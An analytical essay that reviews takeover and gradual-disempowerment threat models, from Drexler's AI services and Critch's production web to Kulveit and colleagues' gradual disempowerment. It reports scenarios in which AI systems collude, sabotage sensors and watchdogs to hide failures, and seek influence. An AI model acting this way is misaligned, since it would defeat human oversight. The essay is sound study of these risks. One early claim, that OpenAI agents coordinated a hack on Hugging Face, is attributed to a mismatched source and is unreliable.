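Drexler was more confident that people could prevent deliberate collusion. Collusion is easiest when systems are few and similar, deal with one another repeatedly, and can succeed even if some refuse to join in. Developers can make it harder by using many systems with different training, knowledge and roles, and by ensuring that a single defector can make the collusion fail. For example, a system rewarded for finding faults in a design has little reason to protect the system that produced it.

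Having many AI systems is not enough to prevent them from coordinating. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used unsanctioned message boards to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The agents came from one developer, so they probably lacked the variety that Drexler's argument requires.

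### Open agencies and language models

In 2023 Drexler developed the idea into the "open agency model", which patterns AI for large projects on an organisation rather than an individual. Some models propose alternative plans, and others criticise the plans and predict their results. People choose a plan, and other systems carry it out in limited steps while still others check the results. A council's bus network already works roughly like this. The new name makes it clearer that Drexler was not trying to do without agency. The organisation as a whole can pursue a large goal, but it plans in the open, through parts that outsiders can question or replace.

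The same year, Drexler looked back at his report in the light of language models. OpenAI had published its first paper on GPT-2 only a month after the report came out. He judged that his own abstract picture of how AI develops and is organised still fitted quite well, though the technology had gone in directions far from anything he had anticipated. In 2019 he had found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. He defines a service by its task rather than by the software behind it, so one broad model can fill many roles. But if the planner, the critic and the monitor are copies of one model, they may share the same blind spots, which would weaken his defence against collusion.

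Drexler still considered agents a concern. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his statement that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated". The post argues that anyone who has safe general AI can probably use the same methods to build an unsafe agent. It adds that every approach carries this danger, which is therefore little reason to reject any one line of safety research. Drexler had acknowledged the danger in 2019, when he expected somebody to build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it.

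Drexler proposed preparing for advanced AI agents before they appeared. AI services would test possible attacks against possible defences, and governments or others would then set up security systems with far more resources than any attacker. This would require enough surveillance to put a reliable upper limit on what any untrustworthy group could physically do. Ngo thought it unwise to rely on global coordination to stop people from building such agents. Drexler wanted the security services to be impartial, but left open who would run them. An organisation able to enforce such limits on every state would have much of the power of Bostrom's singleton. Without one, rival states would have to agree to inspect one another.

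## Automated firms and failure without a culprit, 2016 to 2023

Drexler's services work for clients, which may be other programs, but the chain of clients eventually leads to a person who wants something. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander asked what would happen if the chain no longer led to a person. He had mentioned such an economy in his review of *The Age of Em*, and many readers had doubted that it could exist.

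His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs the business. Each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy would keep building mines, roads and factories without benefiting anyone.

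Alexander then argued against himself. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to those companies, so all of them should serve human demand, directly or indirectly. People also bought the first shares, so the ultimate owners should be human, however many funds own other funds. He thought these links to people could fail only by accident. One company might turn steel into mining robots while another used mining robots to produce steel, and the two could trade forever with no other customers. Or there might be a hundred layers of companies between a mine and a consumer, each slightly out of line with the next. If every layer preserved 99% of the original purpose (an invented figure), only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, would remain at the end.

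He also worried about regulation. Somebody could write a ride-sharing app that took payment in digital currency and used some of the money to reward people who ran it on their computers. A government could arrest the programmer, but there would be no company to close.

Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before an economy could form around it. The ascended economy was where he thought Hanson's assumptions would lead without humanlike ems.

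### Targets that come apart from what people want

The first half of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) weakens Alexander's reassurance about human owners. Christiano compared getting Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. A campaign can do the first by trying many messages and keeping whichever works, but trial and error is little use for the second because nobody can quickly measure success. Machine learning widens the gap between how well the two tasks can be done, since it can search huge numbers of strategies for anything it can score.

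Many institutions already depend on such scores. A police force that wants fewer complaints and a stronger public sense of security can at first achieve both by preventing crime. As the search for better scores gets more powerful, hiding failures and suppressing complaints begin to work better than preventing crime. Similarly, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. The last owner in Alexander's chain could therefore be human and still control very little.

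For a while, people notice these problems, choose better measures and forbid the worst abuses. Eventually that job becomes too complicated for them, so they automate it, and the automated system also needs a measurable target. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thought there might be no point at which people agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for some time.

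Humanity survives this half of the story and may spread to other stars, but with little say in what happens there. This half resembles what later writers called gradual disempowerment. In the second half, which is more abrupt, AI systems that have learned to seek influence stop cooperating during some crisis, and too many fail at once for people to recover.

Christiano said on AXRP (2021) that people might not be able to reverse even the slow version. Once they had delegated work to something like a hundred billion AI workers, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that doesn't want to go back.

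### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted in March 2021, describes how competition gives firms a reason to hand over control even if their owners have doubts. Alexander had relied on accidents and Christiano on bad measures. Critch's story begins as the management software described earlier spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing chief executives. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions start to fall behind.

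Automated companies also negotiate faster, and a small economy forms among those in materials, construction, property and utilities. It gains new manufacturers that can build almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Together, these companies can operate without buying from anyone else. One develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have no human workers, though the staff who leave receive very generous retirement packages.

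Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Courts can't help much, because American antitrust policy focuses mainly on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. Board members begin to wonder whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure, the factories are too well defended to stop, and people depend on them for food and shelter. The companies have less and less reason to please anybody, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

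The story has a definite endpoint, human extinction, but no earlier event settles the outcome. One could date the first management program and the last human death, but it would be hard to name the day people lost control.

Critch wrote several versions of the story. He changed who does what and left the ending alone.

| Version | Work that software takes over first | Money | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
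| 1a | Management | Firms abandon banks for digital currencies | Cannot follow the transactions |
| 1b | Engineering | As in 1a | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Some banks automate and keep up | Demand detailed reports, then compete for business by loosening rules |
| 1d | Deal-making | A company launches a new digital currency | React slowly because the newcomers seem helpful |

In 1b, programming is automated first, and a program that decides what to build comes later. In 1c, regulators resist more, making the companies and their banks explain how their spending will benefit society. But countries that scrutinize the companies less attract more of them and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Some citizens call for a shutdown, but their governments can't find a way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

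### What keeps the process going

Critch called this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), meaning that it reaches the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others continue and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. Critch added that it may be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than one person. By analogy, shutting down or fixing one AI company might be harder, and would achieve less, than changing the conditions under which all of them compete.

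He thought that a process this robust probably contains a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from its course. A thermostat is a simple example, since it turns on the heating whatever made the room cold. In the production web, competition is the control loop. A firm that keeps its human managers is slower and more expensive, so it loses customers until it automates or closes. The same happens to an old-fashioned bank or a country with strict rules. The order of events therefore matters little, and either managers or engineers can lose their jobs first, as long as both eventually do.

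Some such processes are useful. Critch supported a proposal to have regulators compete in a kind of market so that oversight could keep pace with the technology. He also warned against treating a RAAP as an agent with a plan.

The different versions illustrate the idea but do not test it, because Critch chose the ending each time. A test would look for places where the loop breaks. One reviewer, who made everyone they mentored study the post, doubted its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. Such friction would certainly slow the events in the story, but it would stop them only if it held back the fastest firms as well as the average one.

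In the fast version, 1d, described earlier, deal-making software organisations spread through the economy within months. One organisation wins over the public with free solar-powered houses, at first 10,000 a day, while others run anonymous news sites that present the new economy favourably. Another persuades every nuclear power to disarm, with armed drones visiting some of the leaders. Three organisations run the self-copying factories. One gets ahead, but the three avoid a war by dividing the planet and the space above it into sectors, and each fortifies its own against the others. Many actors remain when humanity dies out, and there is still no singleton. Critch thought self-copying factories were more likely with several powers than with one, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

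### Why would loyal firms lose?

Christiano asked in the comments why the owners do so badly. A company whose software is loyal to its shareholders can automate fully, join the same network of trades and reinvest as much as any rival. Competition forces it to produce efficiently but doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds, which it could pay out later. If drinking water became scarce, the company could work as hard to secure water as other firms do to secure electricity. Its software could also tell the board what was going wrong.

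He argued that looking after people would cost too little to matter. He estimated that if investors save 99% of their income on average and one saves only 95%, that investor's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, however, the investor's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so their share falls by only 31%.

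But this depends on people saving nearly everything. By the same formula, an owner who saved 25%, roughly the global average that Christiano mentioned, would end up with about a thousandth of their original share. Christiano answered that a good life for everybody would take only a small part of such a rich economy, so people could easily afford to save the rest. His answer works only for people who own something to begin with. It also assumes that loyal firms earn the same return as their rivals, which Critch disputed.

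Critch replied with a story about a board and its automated chief executive. At first they meet regularly so that the board can correct the software. The meetings slow the company down, so the board eventually tells the software to act without meeting first. The software may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes boards at other companies would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

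In a made-up example, two companies are each worth 10 to their owners if both keep their meetings. If only one drops them, it takes customers from the other and is worth 12, while its rival is worth 4. If both drop them, both drift away from what their owners want and are worth 6 each. Each board does better by dropping the meetings whatever the other does, but both would prefer 10 to 6. Critch therefore wanted more researchers to work on how companies and countries using AI could bargain with one another. He thought technology companies would already try hard to make their systems do what the companies wanted.

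Christiano doubted that they would try hard enough, since a system that merely appeared to do a good job might satisfy them. He also thought the software Critch described was misaligned, because it kept a board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wanted, which he considered a standard example of misalignment. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, in which small shortfalls add up over many decisions.

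The disagreement was partly about a word, but another commenter pointed out that it also depended on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can correct the software in a couple of days, and companies that do so still lose to companies that don't, then competition alone can pull nearly loyal systems away from what their owners want, as Critch feared. If correcting the software takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training it, then it was never close to loyal, and Christiano's diagnosis is better. Neither Critch nor Christiano had data on this in 2021.

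Someone else questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe, or by ruining another company in which they own shares. Software that continued today's business practices would cause the same harms.

Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the 2008 debate, thought governments would step in, since a few large powers control most of the relevant industry and regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. Even roughly honest AI advisers would tell leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman expected the leaders to respond as they had to nuclear weapons, and more decisively than they had to climate change. He acknowledged that intervention could fail if AI let tiny firms and countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

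Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. There is no probability for the production web itself, so these figures are the closest thing to a forecast in the exchange.

Christiano was right about the story as written, since Critch says the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of numbers tuned to produce successful business practices, and few people would call such a company loyal to its owners. Critch better explained why companies would use such software after their boards had started to worry. His argument depends on supervision being expensive enough to decide which companies win, and on agreement coming too late. Christiano's depends on honest software, secure property and owners who invest most of what they earn.

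### The same world with misaligned machines

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he described as similar. An "outer" failure is a flaw in the goal that developers train a system to pursue, rather than in how well the system learns that goal. In the story, alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those scales.

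In this story, each machine looks for plans that people will approve of in hindsight. Early failures include an automated Ponzi scheme and a factory that fabricates its earnings reports. Customers discover such frauds within months, so developers train the next systems to avoid disapproval over longer periods. They also deploy more sensors and AI watchdogs. The machines that build the sensors leave weaknesses in them, which later attackers can exploit as long as they keep everything looking fine. A defence system lets invaders take a city because the invaders help make it look safe. In the end, the cameras show happy scenes and the records contain good news, but people have lost control of what is actually happening.

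In Critch's scenario, companies use up things that people need while supplying plenty of what they buy. In Christiano's, machines corrupt the measurements that would reveal a problem, so even a well-run government would see nothing wrong. Christiano argued that each machine was aiming at the wrong thing, and that the disaster did not come from helpful machines interacting badly. Better training of individual systems could therefore prevent it, he thought.

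One reader thought the two stories described much the same failure, with Critch emphasising poor coordination and Christiano poor alignment. The reader suggested that fixing either problem would make both stories much less plausible, and Critch agreed. Christiano accepted that deals between institutions, wiser leaders or a strong world government could have prevented the failure in his story.

### Sorting risks by who is responsible

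*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) included the production web in a general classification of large-scale harms from AI. Its method comes from safety engineering, where fault trees use a series of yes-or-no questions to place every possible failure in a category. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had previously written mostly about one human and one machine.

| Question about the AI's creators | If the answer is no |
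|---|---|
| Is one identifiable group mainly accountable for the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Did they expect it to have a major effect on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
| Were they acting mainly for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation |

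If the last answer is yes, the harm belongs to Type 6, state weaponisation. The production web and the "flash crash" of 2010 both belong to Type 1. In the flash crash, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares in minutes, but people reversed most of the damage.

In a smaller invented example, employers use a free program to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. People who resemble past convicts can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same program, which directs them towards the unemployed. The program then bases its next predictions partly on the resulting arrests. The programmer, the employers and the police all contribute to the harm, though none of them planned it.

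Critch and Russell also revised the production web. In the 2021 version, the companies' goal was roughly to maximise production, and Christiano asked why any company would want that. In the revised version, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which they learned by imitating human executives. This is more believable, but it also means Christiano was partly right, because the software has copied how executives behave without copying what the owners care about.

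This version also has a different ending, with a decision that comes after all the good options have gone. The web becomes more harmful than useful, too gradually for the characters to see it happen, and humanity eventually has to decide when and how to shut it down. The outcomes range from decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine, at best, to a war with the companies or extinction before anyone can organise a defence.

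Critch and Russell looked to food regulation for a remedy. A little lead in one meal is imperceptible, but lead in everyone's meals slowly damages a whole society's mental health. Diners could not detect this, so an agency tests the food. Critch and Russell pointed out that the United States had no comparably powerful regulator for algorithms. Such a regulator would interrupt the control loop if it covered every competitor, but in Critch's version 1c it fails because companies can move to a country without one.

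### A human economy beside an AI economy

Economists have since put the self-contained AI economy into a formal framework. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe output as

Y = F(K, G(H, AI)),

where K is physical capital, including computers and robots, H is human mental work, and G combines human and AI thinking. Machines need instructions and instructions need machines, so neither can replace the other. Human and AI thinking may complement each other at first. Once AI can do every essential task, people's share of income tends towards zero. The share going to AI software eventually does too, because software is easy to copy and hardware becomes the bottleneck. Owners of physical capital end up with nearly everything.

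This still leaves the income with human owners. In a further scenario, the AI keeps its earnings, either because companies gave it that authority under competitive pressure or because the AI took that authority itself. If it respects human property, two economies accumulate capital side by side. The human economy is relatively stagnant, while the AI economy booms and needs less and less from outside. Growiec and colleagues cite the production web paper on this point. The human share of the world's capital gradually approaches zero.

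Suppose AI starts with 1% of all capital and doubles its holdings every year, while human holdings grow by 2% a year. AI owns more than half of all capital after seven years and about 89% after ten. Yet by then people are 22% richer, and nobody has taken anything from them. Inequality among humans may decline after an initial rise. In the equations, capital owned by AI affects a country's people the same way as capital owned by foreigners.

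The framework doesn't predict how fast this would happen, since it leaves markets and preferences largely unspecified. It also assumes, without explaining why, that the AI respects property. Hanson had argued in 2008 that AIs would protect property because they needed it themselves. In Growiec and colleagues' next scenario, the AI does not respect property. The two economies compete for finite energy, land and minerals, and a sufficiently capable AI takes the humans' share. Human incomes would then be whatever the AI chose, possibly zero, and taxes or a basic income would no longer make a difference.

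## Losing influence without a takeover: gradual disempowerment, 2025 to 2026

Critch's production web shows how companies could stop needing people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extended the idea beyond companies, arguing that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI seizing power. They also published the argument that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

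Kulveit and colleagues began by asking why societies serve people as well as they do. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, spread ideas and carry out orders, so institutions that ruin their own people tend to fail. The researchers think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

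If AI does the work that people do now, institutions will no longer depend on people for it. People will also be less able to steer institutions deliberately, since a strike has little effect on an employer with no human staff. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its operator asked.

### The economy, culture and the state

Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. If AI replaces workers, their income goes elsewhere, along with the power to decide what gets made.

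Employers have reasons to speed up automation, since they can copy an AI worker in moments and pay no payroll tax on it. Students may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people and more need for AI. Wages may also be a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before it is complete.

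Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. For example, if a household's income doubles while the price of food triples, it can buy a third less food, even though entertainment might be almost free.

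Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas have spread through people who believe and repeat them, so an ideology that destroys its followers limits its own spread. AI systems could write, pass on and respond to ideas among themselves, which would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

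*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It says that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but the source it cites for this is from 2014.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that troops will refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated forces would remove that worry. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI use soon, while governments still have a reason to care what citizens want. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong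 about the last two. Most Saudi and Omani citizens are fairly comfortable but have little say in government, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's source of income does not by itself determine how much say its citizens have.

### How one loss weakens the next correction

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which these systems check one another can also spread harm between them. States regulate markets, for instance, and public opinion restrains states. But tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking.

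A remedy in one area can also make problems worse in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. Households are financially secure, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Citizens who want to protest must then challenge the institution that provides their income. Similarly, a government that gets the power to block AI propaganda can also use that power to block criticism.

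*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. People delegate decisions all the time and remain in charge because they can change the rules or choose somebody else.

For gradual disempowerment to be irreversible, AI would have to do nearly all the work that gives people leverage, including policing and soldiering. Votes and shares would have to stop giving their holders real control. People would have to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together, because any one of these that still worked for them could help repair the others. And countries that kept people in charge would have to give that up or fall far behind, since otherwise they could offer an example and a refuge. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect each of these, but no probabilities or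 dates, and they think people can still intervene.

In a 2024 post, Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

### Many moderate harms and a final shock

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route to disaster in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event ruins humanity, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to the way minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to a significant total.

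Her method comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. An error in one AI model may corrupt the output of others that rely on it, and the error grows if their output feeds back into the first model. The network can absorb such errors for a long time, then fail abruptly once it passes a threshold.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new ones have not appeared in large numbers. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Convincing fakes make it hard to verify even a message from a friend, and people censor themselves because somebody might be watching. None of these problems would destroy civilisation alone. Society partly recovers from some of them, so her diagram of the process zigzags, but society becomes more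 fragile overall.

This account ends in a collapse, which is a climax of a kind. But the final shock matters less here than the committee's vote does in *AI 2027*, because a healthier society would have survived the same shock and a fragile one that escaped it might collapse in the next one.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people can lose control of their institutions without a collapse, even while those institutions become richer and more efficient. The two accounts therefore call for different precautions. Backup power stations and spare cash would help Kasirzadeh's society survive a shock, but would not help people whose government runs well without them. Later writers sometimes merge the two accounts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in Kasirzadeh's terms, with a critical event at the end, but illustrates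 it with AI displacing workers until they can't afford to live.

### Jedlička's case against a smooth decline

In both accounts, society slides towards disaster with little resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that this makes the accounts unlikely to come true as written. He points out that their feedback loops only make things worse. In his view, they leave out feedback that would slow the process. For example, layoffs can lead to strikes, which lead to new rules that make automation less attractive.

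He blames a habit of treating technology as active and society as passive. This habit leads the scenarios to neglect how people interpret events. If depositors believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, if the public blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused, the political reaction will still be against AI.

The scenarios also contain little about organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Recent opponents of AI have held hunger strikes and tried to poison training data, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did.

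He expects conflict among people as well as between people and machines. Those whose jobs and investments depend on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", while those who have lost work or independence become "anti-AI radicals". Private life could add to this division, as some people grow attached to AI companions and others resent systems that seem to tell them what to do.

Countries will differ too. The European Union has stronger job protection than the United States, and China's Communist Party controls companies and public debate more tightly. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. He expects many branching paths, some of which may depend on a single political decision.

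The word "singularity" usually means a point at which AI advances so far that it transforms society. Jedlička's main proposal is to separate this technical threshold from what he calls a social singularity, a break in society caused by the expectation that the threshold is near. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or slow regulation doesn't count.

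An election could be fought over forecasts that most office jobs will vanish within five years, and the winners could take control of the country's data centres while most of those jobs still exist. The forecast would then have changed events, and might have prevented the future it described. Jedlička allows that people might instead ignore the warnings, or that a government might crush a revolt and come out stronger. But a scenario that seemed to have no decisive moment could still have one, brought about by crowds and governments instead of a laboratory.

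Jedlička makes the older accounts sound somewhat smoother than they are. Kasirzadeh includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes, mandatory human oversight and the possibility of revolution. They expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because costlier limits create stronger incentives to evade them. Still, he is right that neither paper explains when opposition would succeed.

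His examples don't settle that either. The Luddites lost, and the machines spread. The screenwriters won some limits on AI, but the studios still needed screenwriters, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of dependence to disappear. Resistance therefore has its best chance before AI can replace the people resisting.

Jedlička concedes that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt, and that societies' past success at correcting themselves does not guarantee that they could do so against an AI more intelligent than people. He gives no probabilities and thinks the timing of a social break is very hard to predict.

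### Owners, advisers and kings

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that a gradual loss of influence should be easier to correct than a sudden takeover, because people can study it as it happens and use AI to respond. He also doubts that everyone would lose. People without wages could still own shares, and AI could invest for them. If AIs earned wages, these might fall to the AIs' running costs, as ems' wages do, leaving them nothing to save, and governments could tax anything left over.

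Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a few owners and officials. He sees no reason why those few would also lose power if their AI systems were honest and loyal. As Shulman argued about the production web, they would get a warning, and the few dozen people running the leading companies and countries should be able to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that universal disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

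Kulveit replied in the comments that leaders often serve institutions more than they command them. English kings once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how it is used. An AI that is loyal to a state may treat the state's human leaders the same way. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like a violent takeover. The objection is good history, but the modern monarchy still shows that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

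One of Kulveit's coauthors added that leaders might understand the danger and accept it. Someone could choose to be rich and powerful for a century and let an AI do as it pleases afterwards. Each person who makes that choice puts pressure on rivals to do the same. Another coauthor, David Duvenaud, imagined rival factions inside a government competing to rewrite its AI's instructions. In his scenario, the AI fails to arrange global cooperation and ends up pursuing the growth of one power structure, while everyone else loses out permanently.

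Davidson then tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs. Their customers prefer advisers that flatter them, and the companies stop selling truthful ones because their warnings make the companies look bad. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that diverts more than 99% of the value it creates to its own purposes. He found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

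Some evidence suggests that customers like advice that weakens them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, using an automated tool to find those that could lead users to believe something false, adopt judgements that were not really theirs, or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a distorted picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas worked on both this study and the original disempowerment paper.

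In one pattern, users asked the AI to write complete romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. Some people later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. In the feedback data, these conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

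These results support Davidson's fear that the market could reward flattery. They don't measure gradual disempowerment, because somebody who gets bad advice may still have a job, a vote and other advisers. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two could be linked, because if people working with AI outcompete people working alone, and their work reflects their own values less, society could drift away from people's values well before AI works independently.

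*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a formal index of disempowerment for one person with one adviser. The index is what the person could have achieved alone at the start minus what they can now expect to achieve, both judged by their original goals. Suppose, in invented units, that someone could have achieved 60 alone. If the adviser raises this to 75, the index is −15, a benefit. If years of reliance leave them with only 50, the index is 10, a loss. In the model, the adviser's growing influence reduces what the person could achieve without its advice. The model holds the person's goals fixed, so it leaves out advisers that change what people want.

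Matthew Barnett raised a more basic objection in a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper. He argued that a peaceful decline in human power might not be bad, since aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution and few people now regret it. Duvenaud asked whether this amounted to surrendering in advance to whoever takes over. Barnett's comparison depends on whether AIs matter morally as the rising classes did, which is a separate question from whether the decline would correct itself.

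### When slow loss corrects itself

Much depends on how the power to push back changes as influence falls. An invented model shows why. Let H be the influence people have, from 0 for none to 1 for full control. Suppose automation removes 5% of it each year and people win some back:

yearly change in H = −0.05H + 0.25H²(1 − H).

The factor 1 − H means that people push harder the more influence they have lost. H is squared because people need influence of their own, and allies who also have some, to resist successfully.

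| Influence now | Lost in a year | Regained in a year | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 points | 3.2 points | Falling |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 3.1 points | Rising |
| 20% | 1.0 point | 0.8 points | Falling |

Influence settles at about 72% if it starts above about 28%. If it starts below that, it falls towards zero, however angry people are. If automation removes 7% a year instead of 5%, influence falls towards zero from any starting point.

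Jedlička objects, in effect, that gradual scenarios leave out people's ability to resist losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that AI weakens this ability, because strikes, taxes and human soldiers come to matter less. Nobody has measured either the pressure eroding human influence or people's ability to resist it, so the dispute remains open.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a decline driven by three problems that make one another worse. Governments chase visible crises and neglect hidden long-term problems. As a result, they lose the experts and money needed for prevention. AI systems also keep applying values that people have since revised. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern falls too low to recover in practice within 15 to 20 years. Giving people ways to contest AI decisions and reserving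 some attention for high-impact problems extends this to 25 to 35 years.

Sahoo concludes that such measures only delay the outcome, and proposes protecting budgets for prevention and requiring people to make some decisions themselves. But the model's three mechanisms only reinforce one another, so the decline is largely built in, and Jedlička's objection clearly applies. The number of years also depends on the strength Sahoo assumed for each effect.

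### Measuring human influence

To track gradual disempowerment in the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggested measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, how much AI systems spend unsupervised, and how many major corporate decisions they make. For culture, they suggested measuring the share of widely consumed content that humans create. For the state, they suggested tracking AI's role in drafting policy and the complexity of new laws, as a rough guide to whether citizens can still understand them. They also wanted to track AI's role in lobbying, because lobbying turns economic power into political power.

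Figures like these could rise for harmless reasons. If a hospital's AI starts choosing appointment times, AI makes a larger share of decisions, but patients may have more control over their day. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence as an open problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) found that even for military systems alone, gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal definition. It suggested that repeated measurements over many years might then reveal a decline before the worst effects arrive.

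The available statistics mostly show how widely organisations use AI. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator can capture AI's economic role, and reports that the share of EU businesses using AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. That figure counts a business that uses AI to tidy its emails the same as one that uses AI to choose its suppliers. More informative statistics would measure how often people overrule an AI's decision, how long that takes, and what they lose by doing so.

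## Futures told through markets and statistics, 2025 to 2026

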